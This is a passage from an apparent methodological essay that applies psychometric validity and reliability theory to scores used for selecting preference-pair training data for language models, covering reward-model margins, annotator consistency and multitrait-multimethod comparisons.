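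The first prediction is about the model that will be trained on the data, which may not be the model that produces the score. An implicit margin from a borrowed model automatically satisfies it, because the borrowed model's probabilities don't change when developers choose a different model to train.

Some evidence links preference strength to agreement. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed less often when the responses were closer in quality. But the correlation should be well short of perfect, because five annotators can all notice the same spelling mistake and so agree on a response they only slightly prefer.

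The prediction about capacity applies only to correct labels. When the label is wrong, a more capable model should assign it a lower probability, so the loss should rise. Hard pairs might therefore be distinguished from mislabelled ones by computing the loss with several sizes of the same model and checking whether it falls or rises with size. This method would miss labelling errors that even the largest model also makes.

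A low loss can also be misleading. Messick warns of extraneous clues that let people answer a test question without the ability it is meant to measure. Response length could be such a clue. If the chosen responses in a dataset are usually longer, a model can rank most pairs correctly by length alone, and a developer might wrongly conclude that it has learned to judge their content.

Shen and colleagues expect a preference dataset to help a model less if the model has already trained on it. One of their models, Llama2-7B-chat, had trained on part of HH-RLHF, and it gained less than smaller models did when the amount of data doubled. But it also gained less on datasets released after it, and so did a model of the same size without that training, so size could explain the pattern just as well as prior exposure.

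Analysis can sometimes show, without an experiment, that a score fails a prediction. Cronbach and Meehl describe tests of "empathy" that asked judges to predict how someone they had briefly observed would answer a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how a judge perceived people in general, so they couldn't measure skill at reading a particular person.

The absolute explicit margin can't measure label correctness, because swapping the label doesn't change it. It may still predict correctness if labellers make fewer mistakes on pairs with large margins. An explicit margin from a fixed reward model also can't measure training value, because it is the same before and after the language model learns the pair.

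The table has no row linking difficulty to training value, because Qi and colleagues expect difficult pairs to help training and Gao and colleagues expect them to harm it. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this kind of disagreement. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that a test measures the broader property will persuade the first psychologist that the test has failed. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that people can't publicly validate a measure unless they accept substantially the same network.

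A failed prediction doesn't show which part of the argument is wrong. If annotators agreed no more often on pairs with large explicit margins, the margin might not measure preference strength, strength might have little effect on agreement, or the study might have had too few annotators per pair to detect the effect. Researchers may revise the network in response, but Cronbach and Meehl require them to test the revision on new data, since otherwise they could adjust the theory to fit any result.

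Validation can estimate a range for how much of a measure's variance is relevant to the construct, rather than only passing or failing the measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a problem that requires some creativity, the relevant share has a tentative lower bound of 36% and an upper bound of 84%. Researchers could estimate the same kind of range for an explicit margin, using response length as the irrelevant property and human strength labels as the partly relevant one.

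Some theorists would drop the network. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues that researchers should evaluate theories by how well they explain, and should treat test validation as a separate task. For preference pairs, that would mean asking whether a large margin goes with better training and, if so, why.

### One cause or a composite

Whether scores of the same pair should agree depends on how the construct relates to them. A reflective construct is a single property that causes all the scores, so they should rise and fall together, as the readings of a mercury thermometer and a digital one do when the temperature changes. A formative construct is a composite defined by its parts, and those parts need not agree. For example, a cost-of-living index adds up rent, food and fares. If rent rises while food gets cheaper, the index is no less valid, because nobody assumes that one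 hidden property drives both prices.

The reflective case can be written as two equations, in which q is the common property:

score₁ = a·q + error₁

score₂ = b·q + error₂

If q and both scores have a variance of 1, and the errors are uncorrelated with q and with each other, the correlation between the scores is a × b. For example, if a is 0.8 and b is 0.7, the correlation is 0.56. If the correlation is only 0.05, the smaller of a and b is at most √0.05, or about 0.22, so q explains at most 5% of the variance in at least one of the scores.

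The weak correlation that Deng and colleagues found between explicit and implicit margins therefore counts against the idea that both measure one underlying quality. It would count for less if that quality hardly varied in the data. For example, two scores that each classify labels as correct or incorrect with 80% accuracy, and make their errors independently, correlate at 0.36 if half the labels are correct but at only 0.10 if 95% are.

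Cronbach and Meehl mention another exception, in which a second property raises one score and lowers the other. Response length could affect two margins in this way, and researchers could check by comparing only responses of similar length.

Low correlations between its components do not undermine a composite metric. Huang and colleagues' alignment potential is the size of the explicit margin minus the weighted size of the implicit one. If both sizes have a variance of 1 and equal weight, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. At r = 1 the variance is zero and every pair gets the same score, so the metric depends on the two margins differing.

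A composite needs a different kind of defense, because someone chooses its parts and weights. Averaging UltraFeedback's four ratings gives truthfulness a quarter of the weight. Correlations among the ratings can't show that a quarter is right, because the right weight depends on what the developer wants from the model. A developer building a medical assistant might reasonably weight truthfulness differently from one building a tool for writing fiction.

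High correlations can also mislead, because scores may share a cause other than the intended property. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined benchmark scores from many language models. Standard methods for finding a common factor produced a dominant "capability" that appeared to be a proxy for model size. A statistical model that represented size separately from capabilities removed this factor and fitted the data better. Quality scores could likewise agree for an unintended reason, such as all being higher for long or neatly formatted responses.

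### What a score must do to be valid

Even with complete results on all these predictions, researchers could still dispute whether a metric is valid, because theorists disagree about what validity is. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) require that the attribute exist and that variation in it cause variation in the scores.

This realist view is easiest to justify when a score correlates with the expected variables but doesn't measure the intended attribute. If better responses in a dataset happen to be longer, the difference in word count between two responses will correlate with preference strength and with annotators' agreement. But it doesn't measure which response is better, because correcting an error can improve a response without changing its length. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute affects a score,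 rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

Preference data suit such studies unusually well because a researcher can insert one factual error into a response, keep its length and tone, and score the pair again. Psychologists can't run the equivalent experiment on intelligence, because they can't make a person slightly more intelligent and repeat the test.

The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet, because nobody has shown that quality is a single attribute, and the definition of validity doesn't say how to find out. Training value raises a further problem, because the improvement happens after training and so can't cause a score computed beforehand. A realist could reply that training value is a disposition the data has before training, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. Researchers would then have to show that whatever makes a pair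 useful to the model also affects the score, and a correlation alone wouldn't show that.

In Messick's tradition, validity is instead the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores and the actions based on it. Developers have to choose data before anyone settles which attributes exist, and this view lets them weigh the evidence they have. No single kind of evidence is required. If a training experiment is impractical, stronger evidence of other kinds can partly make up for its absence, provided the whole argument is convincing.

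The interpretive view also covers side effects. Suppose selection by explicit margin removes most of the pairs written in a regional dialect. If the reward model handles the dialect poorly and gives every response a middling score, a measurement fault caused the removal. If the responses really are near-ties, the scores are accurate, and whether to keep the dialect in the data is a policy question. Messick draws the same distinction for tests on which some groups do worse than others.

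Borsboom and colleagues object that validity theory of this kind concentrates on what researchers can know and neglects what exists. A thermometer, for example, measures temperature whether or not anyone has made a good argument that it does. This is a fair objection to calling the judgment itself "validity", but it gives developers no other way to reach a decision. They can learn the facts about a score only through evidence, and even a realist has to judge when there is enough of it.

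A practitioner may have little patience for either position and just want a score that improves training. Cronbach and Meehl accept this attitude for some purposes, as in their block-handling example, where the employer cares only about output at work. Developers can likewise select data with a score, train a model, and measure the result. If the model improves on the tasks they care about, it may not matter to them whether the score reflects preference strength, difficulty, or an unnamed mixture.

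This practical view is weak when conditions change. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a counselor who must forecast behavior in situations no one has studied, and so needs a general idea of what a test measures. Similarly, Shen and colleagues selected pairs with dissimilar responses and compared them with random samples of the same size. The selected pairs often improved the accuracy of a reward model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more. A developer who had tested the rule only on the small model would not have known that it helps larger models so little.

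Repeating the experiment for each new model would solve the problem when training takes little compute, but the largest models require the most. A failed experiment also doesn't show the developer how to repair the dataset, which may need new labels for mislabeled pairs or could be fixed by removing pairs that the model has already learned.

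## Whether each score agrees with itself

Researchers need to test each metric's reliability, meaning its consistency when the measurement is repeated, before comparing it with other metrics, because noise in the scores limits how strongly they can correlate. If retraining a reward model would change most of its margins, those margins can't correlate strongly with anything, so a weak correlation is little evidence about what they measure.

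### What noise does to a correlation

Classical test theory treats each score as a true score plus random error. The true score is only the average that endless repetitions of the measurement would give. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores. If true scores and errors each have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.5.

Independent errors don't change how far two scores rise and fall together, but they do spread each score out more. A correlation divides the shared movement by the spread, so noise shrinks it:

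observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose two scores correlate at 0.30 and have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Dividing 0.30 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, about 0.67, gives a true correlation of about 0.45. With these reliabilities, even two measures of the same property would correlate at only 0.67. Noise can't explain every weak result, though, since the same correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.05 only to about 0.07.

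Which differences count as error depends on what researchers repeat. For a human score, they can ask the same person again or ask someone else. For an implicit margin or a validation loss, they can retrain the model on other data or with another random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples. For an explicit margin, they can retrain the reward model. Running a finished reward model twice on the same text is not a useful test, because it gives practically the same number each time.

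Anything that stays the same across repetitions counts as true score, including a consistent mistake, which is why high reliability is not validity. Counting the words in a response gives a perfectly reliable score that may have nothing to do with its accuracy. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, asked two small language models to score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. One model gave exactly the same number all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and the other did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human ratings. (Tiwari uses "reliability" for agreement with people, which psychologists would treat as evidence of validity.)

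The nine people agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters, so noise in their ratings explains very little of the gap. Both judges also gave scores that were too high, by 23 and 10 points on average. They were 7- and 8-billion-parameter models grading the output of a tiny, very old model, so the judges' correlations are a poor guide to how current judges perform.

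### The same annotator, asked again

Agreement between annotators and consistency within one annotator are different properties. If one person always prefers short answers and another always prefers long ones, each is consistent, but they disagree on every pair where length differs. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports something close to this for ratings of how similar two responses are. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. But when annotators rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. Random ratings would be that close only about half the time.

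A person's ratings can change over time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated a set of images again after six months, and the two rounds agreed only moderately, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on preference pairs. Participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 51 times (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few repeats, the overall rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 79%, and the difference between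 strong and slight preferences could be chance. Still, the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, which should have made the choices easier to repeat.

A repeat rate of 68% has more than one explanation. Leaving ties aside, an annotator who leans toward one response and picks it 80% of the time will repeat a choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a different kind of annotator, who treats some pairs carefully and labels the rest by coin flip. If this annotator has firm preferences but is careful only 60% of the time, both answers to a repeated pair will be careful, and therefore match, 36% of the time. Half of the remaining 64% will match by chance, which again gives a repeat rate of 68%. A developer would want to keep the first annotator's labels and might want to stop paying the second, but can't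 tell them apart by repeat rate.

Either way, the noise limits how well any metric can score against single human labels. A reward model that always predicted the response each of these people leaned toward would still match only 80% of their labels.

Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring annotators by self-consistency because preference data have no true label to check against. An expert who disagrees with an annotator may have different tastes.

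### Ratings of similar items

Most preference datasets never ask anyone to judge the same output twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, therefore looked for accidental repeats and near-repeats in two datasets of ratings. In the larger one, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. In the other, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Developers can turn PRISM's ratings into preference pairs, but PluriHarms contains no responses to compare.

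Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own similar items in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

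The PRISM rate is uncertain, because an appendix repeats the calculation at the same similarity threshold and gets 54.9%, from 43,933 pairs. The paper's average difference of 23.7 points fits the higher rate better. If only a fifth of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by almost 59 points on average. But the higher rate may not measure inconsistency. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to one prompt side by side, and if the pairs in the larger count were matched by prompt alone, they include different responses that people had good reason to score differently.

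Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator may have noticed a real difference.

The same problem is easier to see in PluriHarms, where the 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs to be equivalent in meaning and four to differ in harm. One of the four contrasts a question about how a school records grades with a broader question about pupils' personal details. On those four pairs, people rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases, as the researchers expected a consistent annotator to do. But a difference that large also counts as an inconsistency, so these 106 sensible judgments make up 44% of the 240 inconsistencies.

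The three equivalent pairs give a fairer test. In 16.7% of observations on these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked in different technical language how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one annotator rated the two prompts 100 and 0. Across all annotators, the two wordings averaged 79.6 and 64.7. Random error should mostly cancel out over about 90 people, so a 15-point gap suggests that annotators shared a reaction to the wording or that the prompts were not quite equivalent. The disagreement on a pair about finding weaknesses in software looks more like individual noise, because the averages differed by only 1.1 points even though 22.2% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

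### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such inconsistencies with a taxonomy that ranges from no signal to a strong signal. Non-attitudes are answers from people with no real opinion, and they carry no signal. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant, carry a partial signal. Measurement artefacts come from faults such as a confusing scale or careless reading. Genuine preferences reflect what the annotator values, though they may not yet be settled.

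They applied the taxonomy to 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave ratings at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In the clearest non-attitude, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which counts as a constructed preference because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. A response that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1, which suggests that the annotator didn't read it on one of the two occasions.

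These are shares of cases that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so they don't show that 57% of preference labels are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they see this pattern as support for the taxonomy. However, one of their grounds for calling a case a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. The classification therefore depends partly on the content type, a flaw much like criterion contamination.

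Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time, either. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two responses from the same model together, and these could be identical. Someone who sees the same text twice on one screen may set the sliders differently because the task seems to require a choice.

Inconsistent ratings of similar items don't show that an annotator has no preference, because the annotator may be responding to the difference between the items. Inconsistent ratings of the same item are better evidence, but a cutoff of 15 points also flags people who have firm opinions and use the slider imprecisely. Suppose an annotator's opinions never change, but their ratings vary around those opinions with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two ratings of the same response will differ by at least 15 points about 29% of the time. Yet if the annotator's opinions of different responses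 have a standard deviation of 25 points, the reliability of the ratings is 625 / (625 + 100), or 0.86, which most psychologists would consider good.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this objection. They agree that someone who picks a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from, and they limit their strongest claims to abstract or value-laden judgments. The ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting are hard to explain as imprecision. They could reflect a non-attitude, or the person may have moved the slider without caring where it stopped. A developer would discard the ratings in either case.

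### The 18.6% of majority labels

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis, they used a third measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers divided how much each person's ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied among randomly grouped prompts. They then split the annotators at the median and simulated votes by panels of five.

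This ratio can penalize good judgment. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to cover the range from harmless to clearly harmful, so prompts on one theme can deserve very different ratings. An annotator who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 varies less within the theme than one who gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 90 to a request for instructions, but the first is not the better rater. Uniformly high ratings might help explain why annotators with low ratios gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take that gap as evidence that inconsistency biases the data toward permissive judgments.

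According to an appendix, 17 labels flipped when only the low-ratio half of the annotators voted, and 11 when only the high-ratio half did. Together these make 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. If so, removing the inconsistent half of the annotators flips 17 labels, or 11.3%. Flips are also easy to get in this dataset, because its creators aimed for 64% of prompts to come from the middle of the harm scale. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators matters when panels are small, but it doesn't show that the discarded half had no real opinions.

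A better test would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item project would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat.

### Annotators who disagree with one another

A person's consistency over time matters less to developers if other people would have chosen differently. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual annotations in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they had all answered with ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.268, where 1 is perfect.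 In HelpSteer2, 24% diverged, and agreement was 0.389.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. The columns below add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
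| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Annotators who disagree about this pair may each have a clear preference. In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The instruction could mean describing the server, as one response does, or imitating its command prompt, as the other does.

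Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste and unclear prompts cause most disagreements, and that annotator error causes fewer. Their coding was only moderately consistent (0.59 and 0.58 after correction for chance), so the exact percentages could shift with other coders. The finding still weakens the case for treating low agreement as a sign of a bad pair. The label may well be wrong when some annotators missed a factual mistake, but when they disagree over length, the majority label may correctly record what most people want, and discarding the pair removes information about a common difference in taste.

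Taste can also make the agreement share unreliable. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators prefer one response. That split may be a stable fact about the population, but a panel of five will favor the other response 32% of the time. The usual remedy is to average more annotators. If one annotator's score has reliability ρ, the average of k annotators has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If we treat MultiPref's 0.268 as the reliability of one annotator, which is only roughly right, the average of four annotators has a reliability of 0.59, and reaching 0.9 would take about 25. The extra annotators would give a precise estimate of the average preference, but that average might match few individuals' preferences. Reward models' scores don't reflect this disagreement either. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined labels, and the average gap between its scores for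 two responses was 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, not much below the 1.57 for pairs on which they agreed.

### The order in which models learn pairs

Loss-based scores look much more stable than human ones. Gao and colleagues tracked 300 held-out pairs through 40 training runs, in which they trained each of four language models on ten subsets of the training data. For each run they recorded every pair's learned step, the point after which the model reliably ranks the pair as labelled. Some pairs passed this point almost immediately, while others took more than 900 steps. The order was very consistent across runs, even though the models came from several developers and ranged from about 2 to 9 billion parameters.

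Gao and colleagues averaged over the runs of each model and found rank correlations of 0.926, 0.923, 0.934 and 0.928 between learned step and validation loss.

Averaging over runs makes the correlations higher than they would be between single runs. If one run had a reliability of 0.6, for example, the average of ten would have a reliability of 0.94 by the formula above. Gao and colleagues' selection method averages only three losses per pair, which would give 0.82. That might be good enough to discard the hardest half of a dataset, though pairs near the cutoff would often end up in the wrong half.

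The two scores correlate at 0.93, which is less impressive than it would be for independent measures of difficulty because both come from the same implicit margin. All 40 runs also used DPO and one set of labels. The experiment therefore shows that one method gives stable results, which is evidence of reliability but not validity.

Gao and colleagues argue that the consistent order lets them discuss difficult examples without debating definitions of difficulty. This treats reliability as validity, because the order would be just as stable if it reflected length or labelling errors rather than how hard the pairs are to understand. For example, if every model learned early to favor long responses, the pairs with short chosen responses would come last in every run.

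A score's rankings can also be stable across runs when its values are not, since multiplying all the scores in one run by ten doesn't change a correlation. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes training the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO four times, changing only the random seed. After 1,000 steps the implicit margins were 785, 2219, 152 and 348, a fourteenfold range that the paper attributes to the order of the training data. With IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed margin, the four results were between 4.9 and 7.1. A developer who keeps "the lowest 40%" of DPO margins may get a similar list from each run, but a fixed cutoff such as "every pair below 300" could keep very different amounts of data.

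### Retrained reward models

Explicit margins vary less from seed to seed, at least on average. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), three Bradley-Terry reward models that differed only in their seed ranked 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6% of pairs correctly, and their average absolute margins ranged from 1.45 to 1.57. But a metric for selecting data needs to be stable on individual pairs, and similar averages don't establish that. Two models that are each wrong on a quarter of the pairs could make the same mistakes, or entirely different ones and so disagree on half the dataset.

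*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports results at that level from ten reward models that were trained under identical conditions and then scored the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. On a 20-point scale, the ten scores for a typical chosen response had a standard deviation of about 2. The margins varied less, because subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels any tendency of a model to score everything high or low. The variance of the margin averaged 2.37 on chat pairs (a standard deviation of about 1.5) and 0.09 on reasoning pairs (0.3).

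Reliability depends on how much the margins differ from pair to pair as well as on those variances, so the variances alone aren't enough for the attenuation formula. An error of 1.5 matters little if margins run from 0 to 15, but it obscures the differences if most margins lie between 0 and 2. The contrast between chat and reasoning also means a reward model has no single reliability. A developer who ranks a mixed dataset by explicit margin may get a stable order for the reasoning pairs and a much noisier one for the chat pairs.

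Reliability also falls when the responses differ from those the reward model trained on. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on familiar data, then had each one choose the best of 16 new responses. When two reward models were built on language models from different runs of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), they chose different winners more than half the time. Some of these disagreements were probably over responses of nearly equal quality, but they matter because many developers use reward models to label preference pairs.

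A margin that is stable across retraining may still imply a probability that is too high or too low. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the calibration error on RewardBench was 26.7 percentage points for a baseline language model, and 10.6 and 5.2 for two models trained to predict a range of possible ratings. Poor calibration does not matter to a developer who only sorts pairs by margin, because scaling every margin leaves the order unchanged. It does affect methods that treat margins as probabilities, such as Deng and colleagues' formula for combining two margins.

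## Whether different scores converge, and on what

A reward model and a group of annotators can each give stable scores but measure different things. Comparing their scores helps show whether they measure the same thing, and the comparison is more informative when the two methods have little in common. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, a grid of traits and methods, sets out which correlations to compare with each other.

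### How the matrix works

Each row and column of the matrix stands for one construct measured by one method. The table below shows how researchers might measure label correctness and difficulty with a reward model, a language model's loss, and people. It uses ease, which is difficulty with the sign reversed, to keep the correlations positive.

| Method | Label correctness | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | C1: the explicit margin | E1: how early in its training the reward model learned to rank the pair |
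| Loss | C2: the loss of a very large language model, reversed | E2: the loss of the small model that developers mean to train, reversed |
| People | C3: the share of annotators who agree with the label | E3: experts' guesses at how easily the small model will learn the pair |

This illustrative matrix would support the validity of all six scores. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

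| | C1 | C2 | C3 | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| C2 | 0.56 | (0.85) | | | | |
| C3 | 0.64 | 0.56 | (0.80) | | | |
| E1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | (0.85) | | |
| E2 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.56 | (0.90) | |
| E3 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.56 | (0.75) |

Campbell and Fiske's first rule is that scores from different methods of measuring the same construct should correlate strongly. Here those correlations range from 0.49 to 0.64. They should also be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither construct nor method, which here are 0.15 to 0.19. The hardest rule to satisfy is that they should exceed the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method, which here are all 0.27. A final rule is that the pattern of correlations among the constructs should be the same whichever methods are used, but this is informative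 only with at least three constructs.

The second matrix, also illustrative, has the same reliabilities, so a researcher who checked only those would see no difference.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| C2 | 0.15 | (0.85) | | | | |
| C3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | (0.80) | | | |
| E1 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 | (0.85) | | |
| E2 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
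| E3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.20 | (0.75) |

The explicit margin (C1) is supposed to measure correctness, but here it correlates 0.60 with the reward model's measure of ease and only 0.25 with annotators' agreement. The other methods show the same problem. Each score mostly reflects the method used to produce it, perhaps because the reward model gives extreme scores to certain kinds of text, or because annotators call a pair easy whenever they like the chosen response.

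No published study appears to have filled in such a matrix for preference pairs, but several experiments run for other reasons supply single cells of it.

### Explicit and implicit margins

The experiment by Deng and colleagues comes closest to testing whether different scores converge. They plotted explicit margins against implicit ones for pairs from UltraFeedback and describe the correlation as notably weak. Pairs with high implicit margins had explicit margins of every size, including strongly negative ones, and vice versa. Implicit margins computed with two Llama models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, correlated strongly with each other. An appendix reports minimal correlation between explicit and implicit margins in four more plots, one per dataset, and high correlation between the two Llama models' margins on two datasets. All of this evidence consists of scatter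 plots without coefficients, so readers can't use the results in a formula or compare them exactly with another study's.

The strong correlation is close to what Campbell and Fiske would call reliability. The two Llama models belong to the same family, are trained on the same seed set of pairs, and use the same scoring formula. If the seed set overrepresented some kind of pair, both models' scores would be skewed in the same way. The agreement shows that model size makes little difference to the ranking, at least between 1 and 3 billion parameters, but not that the ranking reflects label correctness, difficulty, or any other particular property.

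The weak correlation is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues take it as a sign that the two margins capture distinct preference patterns, and conclude that developers should combine them. One possibility is that the explicit margin measures how strongly people would prefer the chosen response, while the implicit margin measures what a language model has learned from a little training. If so, there is no particular reason to expect the two to correlate.

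Method variance could produce the same plot if both margins depend a little on correctness and a great deal on how researchers computed them. Measuring a second construct with each method, as the matrix requires, would separate these explanations, but Deng and colleagues had no reason to do so. Their two margins also differ in more than the formula. The explicit margins came from Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on other data, while the implicit ones came from a smaller model trained on 2,000 pairs from the dataset itself. A cleaner comparison would train a reward model and a DPO model from the same starting point on the same pairs. If their margins agreed, the weak correlation would have come from the data or the size of the models, and the distinction between explicit and implicit margins would matter less than it seems.

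Random error weakens any correlation, but noise in the implicit margins is a poor explanation here, since two noisy scores could not correlate strongly with each other. If the two Llama models' margins correlated at 0.8, their average reliability could hardly be below 0.8, though this counts any accident of the shared seed set as signal. The reliability of the explicit margins is more doubtful. In another plot, Deng and colleagues took pairs chosen for their large margins under one strong reward model and scored them with a second model that does about equally well on a standard test. Many of the pairs were ambiguous by the second model's scores.

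Some of this ambiguity is a predictable result of selecting extreme scores. Suppose that two reward models' margins correlate at 0.6. Pairs that lie two standard deviations above the mean for the first model will average only 1.2 above it for the second, because the selection favors pairs that the first model overrates. Both models could still be measuring the same property. A developer who builds a dataset from the largest margins can expect them to shrink when a second model scores the same pairs.

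A correlation can also be low because the data contain only part of the range. In the data of Huang and colleagues, for example, every explicit margin is positive, because the same reward model chose the labels. Suppose that two margins would correlate at 0.50 across all possible labellings. Keeping only the pairs on the positive side of the first margin lowers the correlation to about 0.33. Taking absolute values, as Huang and colleagues also do for the implicit margin, has a similar effect. If two signed margins centred on zero correlate at 0.50, their absolute values correlate at only about 0.22. (Both figures assume that the margins follow a normal distribution.)

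Restricted range therefore helps explain why explicit and implicit margins conflict so often in Huang and colleagues' data. It explains much less about the UltraFeedback result, because GPT-4 supplied those labels and the explicit margins include both positive and negative values. The construct itself may still vary little, as it would if nearly all the labels were right.

Whether Deng and colleagues' method of combining the margins is justified depends on which explanation is right. Their formula treats both margins as evidence of whether the label is correct. If the margins measure different constructs, one of them measures something other than label correctness, and multiplying the probabilities has no clear meaning. The formula also assumes that the margins are independent once the true label is known. A weak overall correlation makes this assumption look reasonable, but it would also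 occur if one margin carried no information about the label. The combined score might still select useful data, but showing that would require a training experiment.

### Reward models and existing labels

Reward models can also be compared with the labels that datasets already have. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used the reward model FsfairX to score both responses in every pair in five public datasets, and counted how often the chosen response scored higher. The reward model agreed with about 70 to 80% of the labels in four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), and with a higher share in the fifth, which consists of computer code with deliberately inserted bugs.

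Guessing would give 50% agreement, so 70 to 80% is roughly 40 to 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The accuracy this implies depends on how the labels' mistakes are related to the reward model's. If both are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, 70% agreement implies that each is right about 82% of the time, and 80% agreement implies about 89%.

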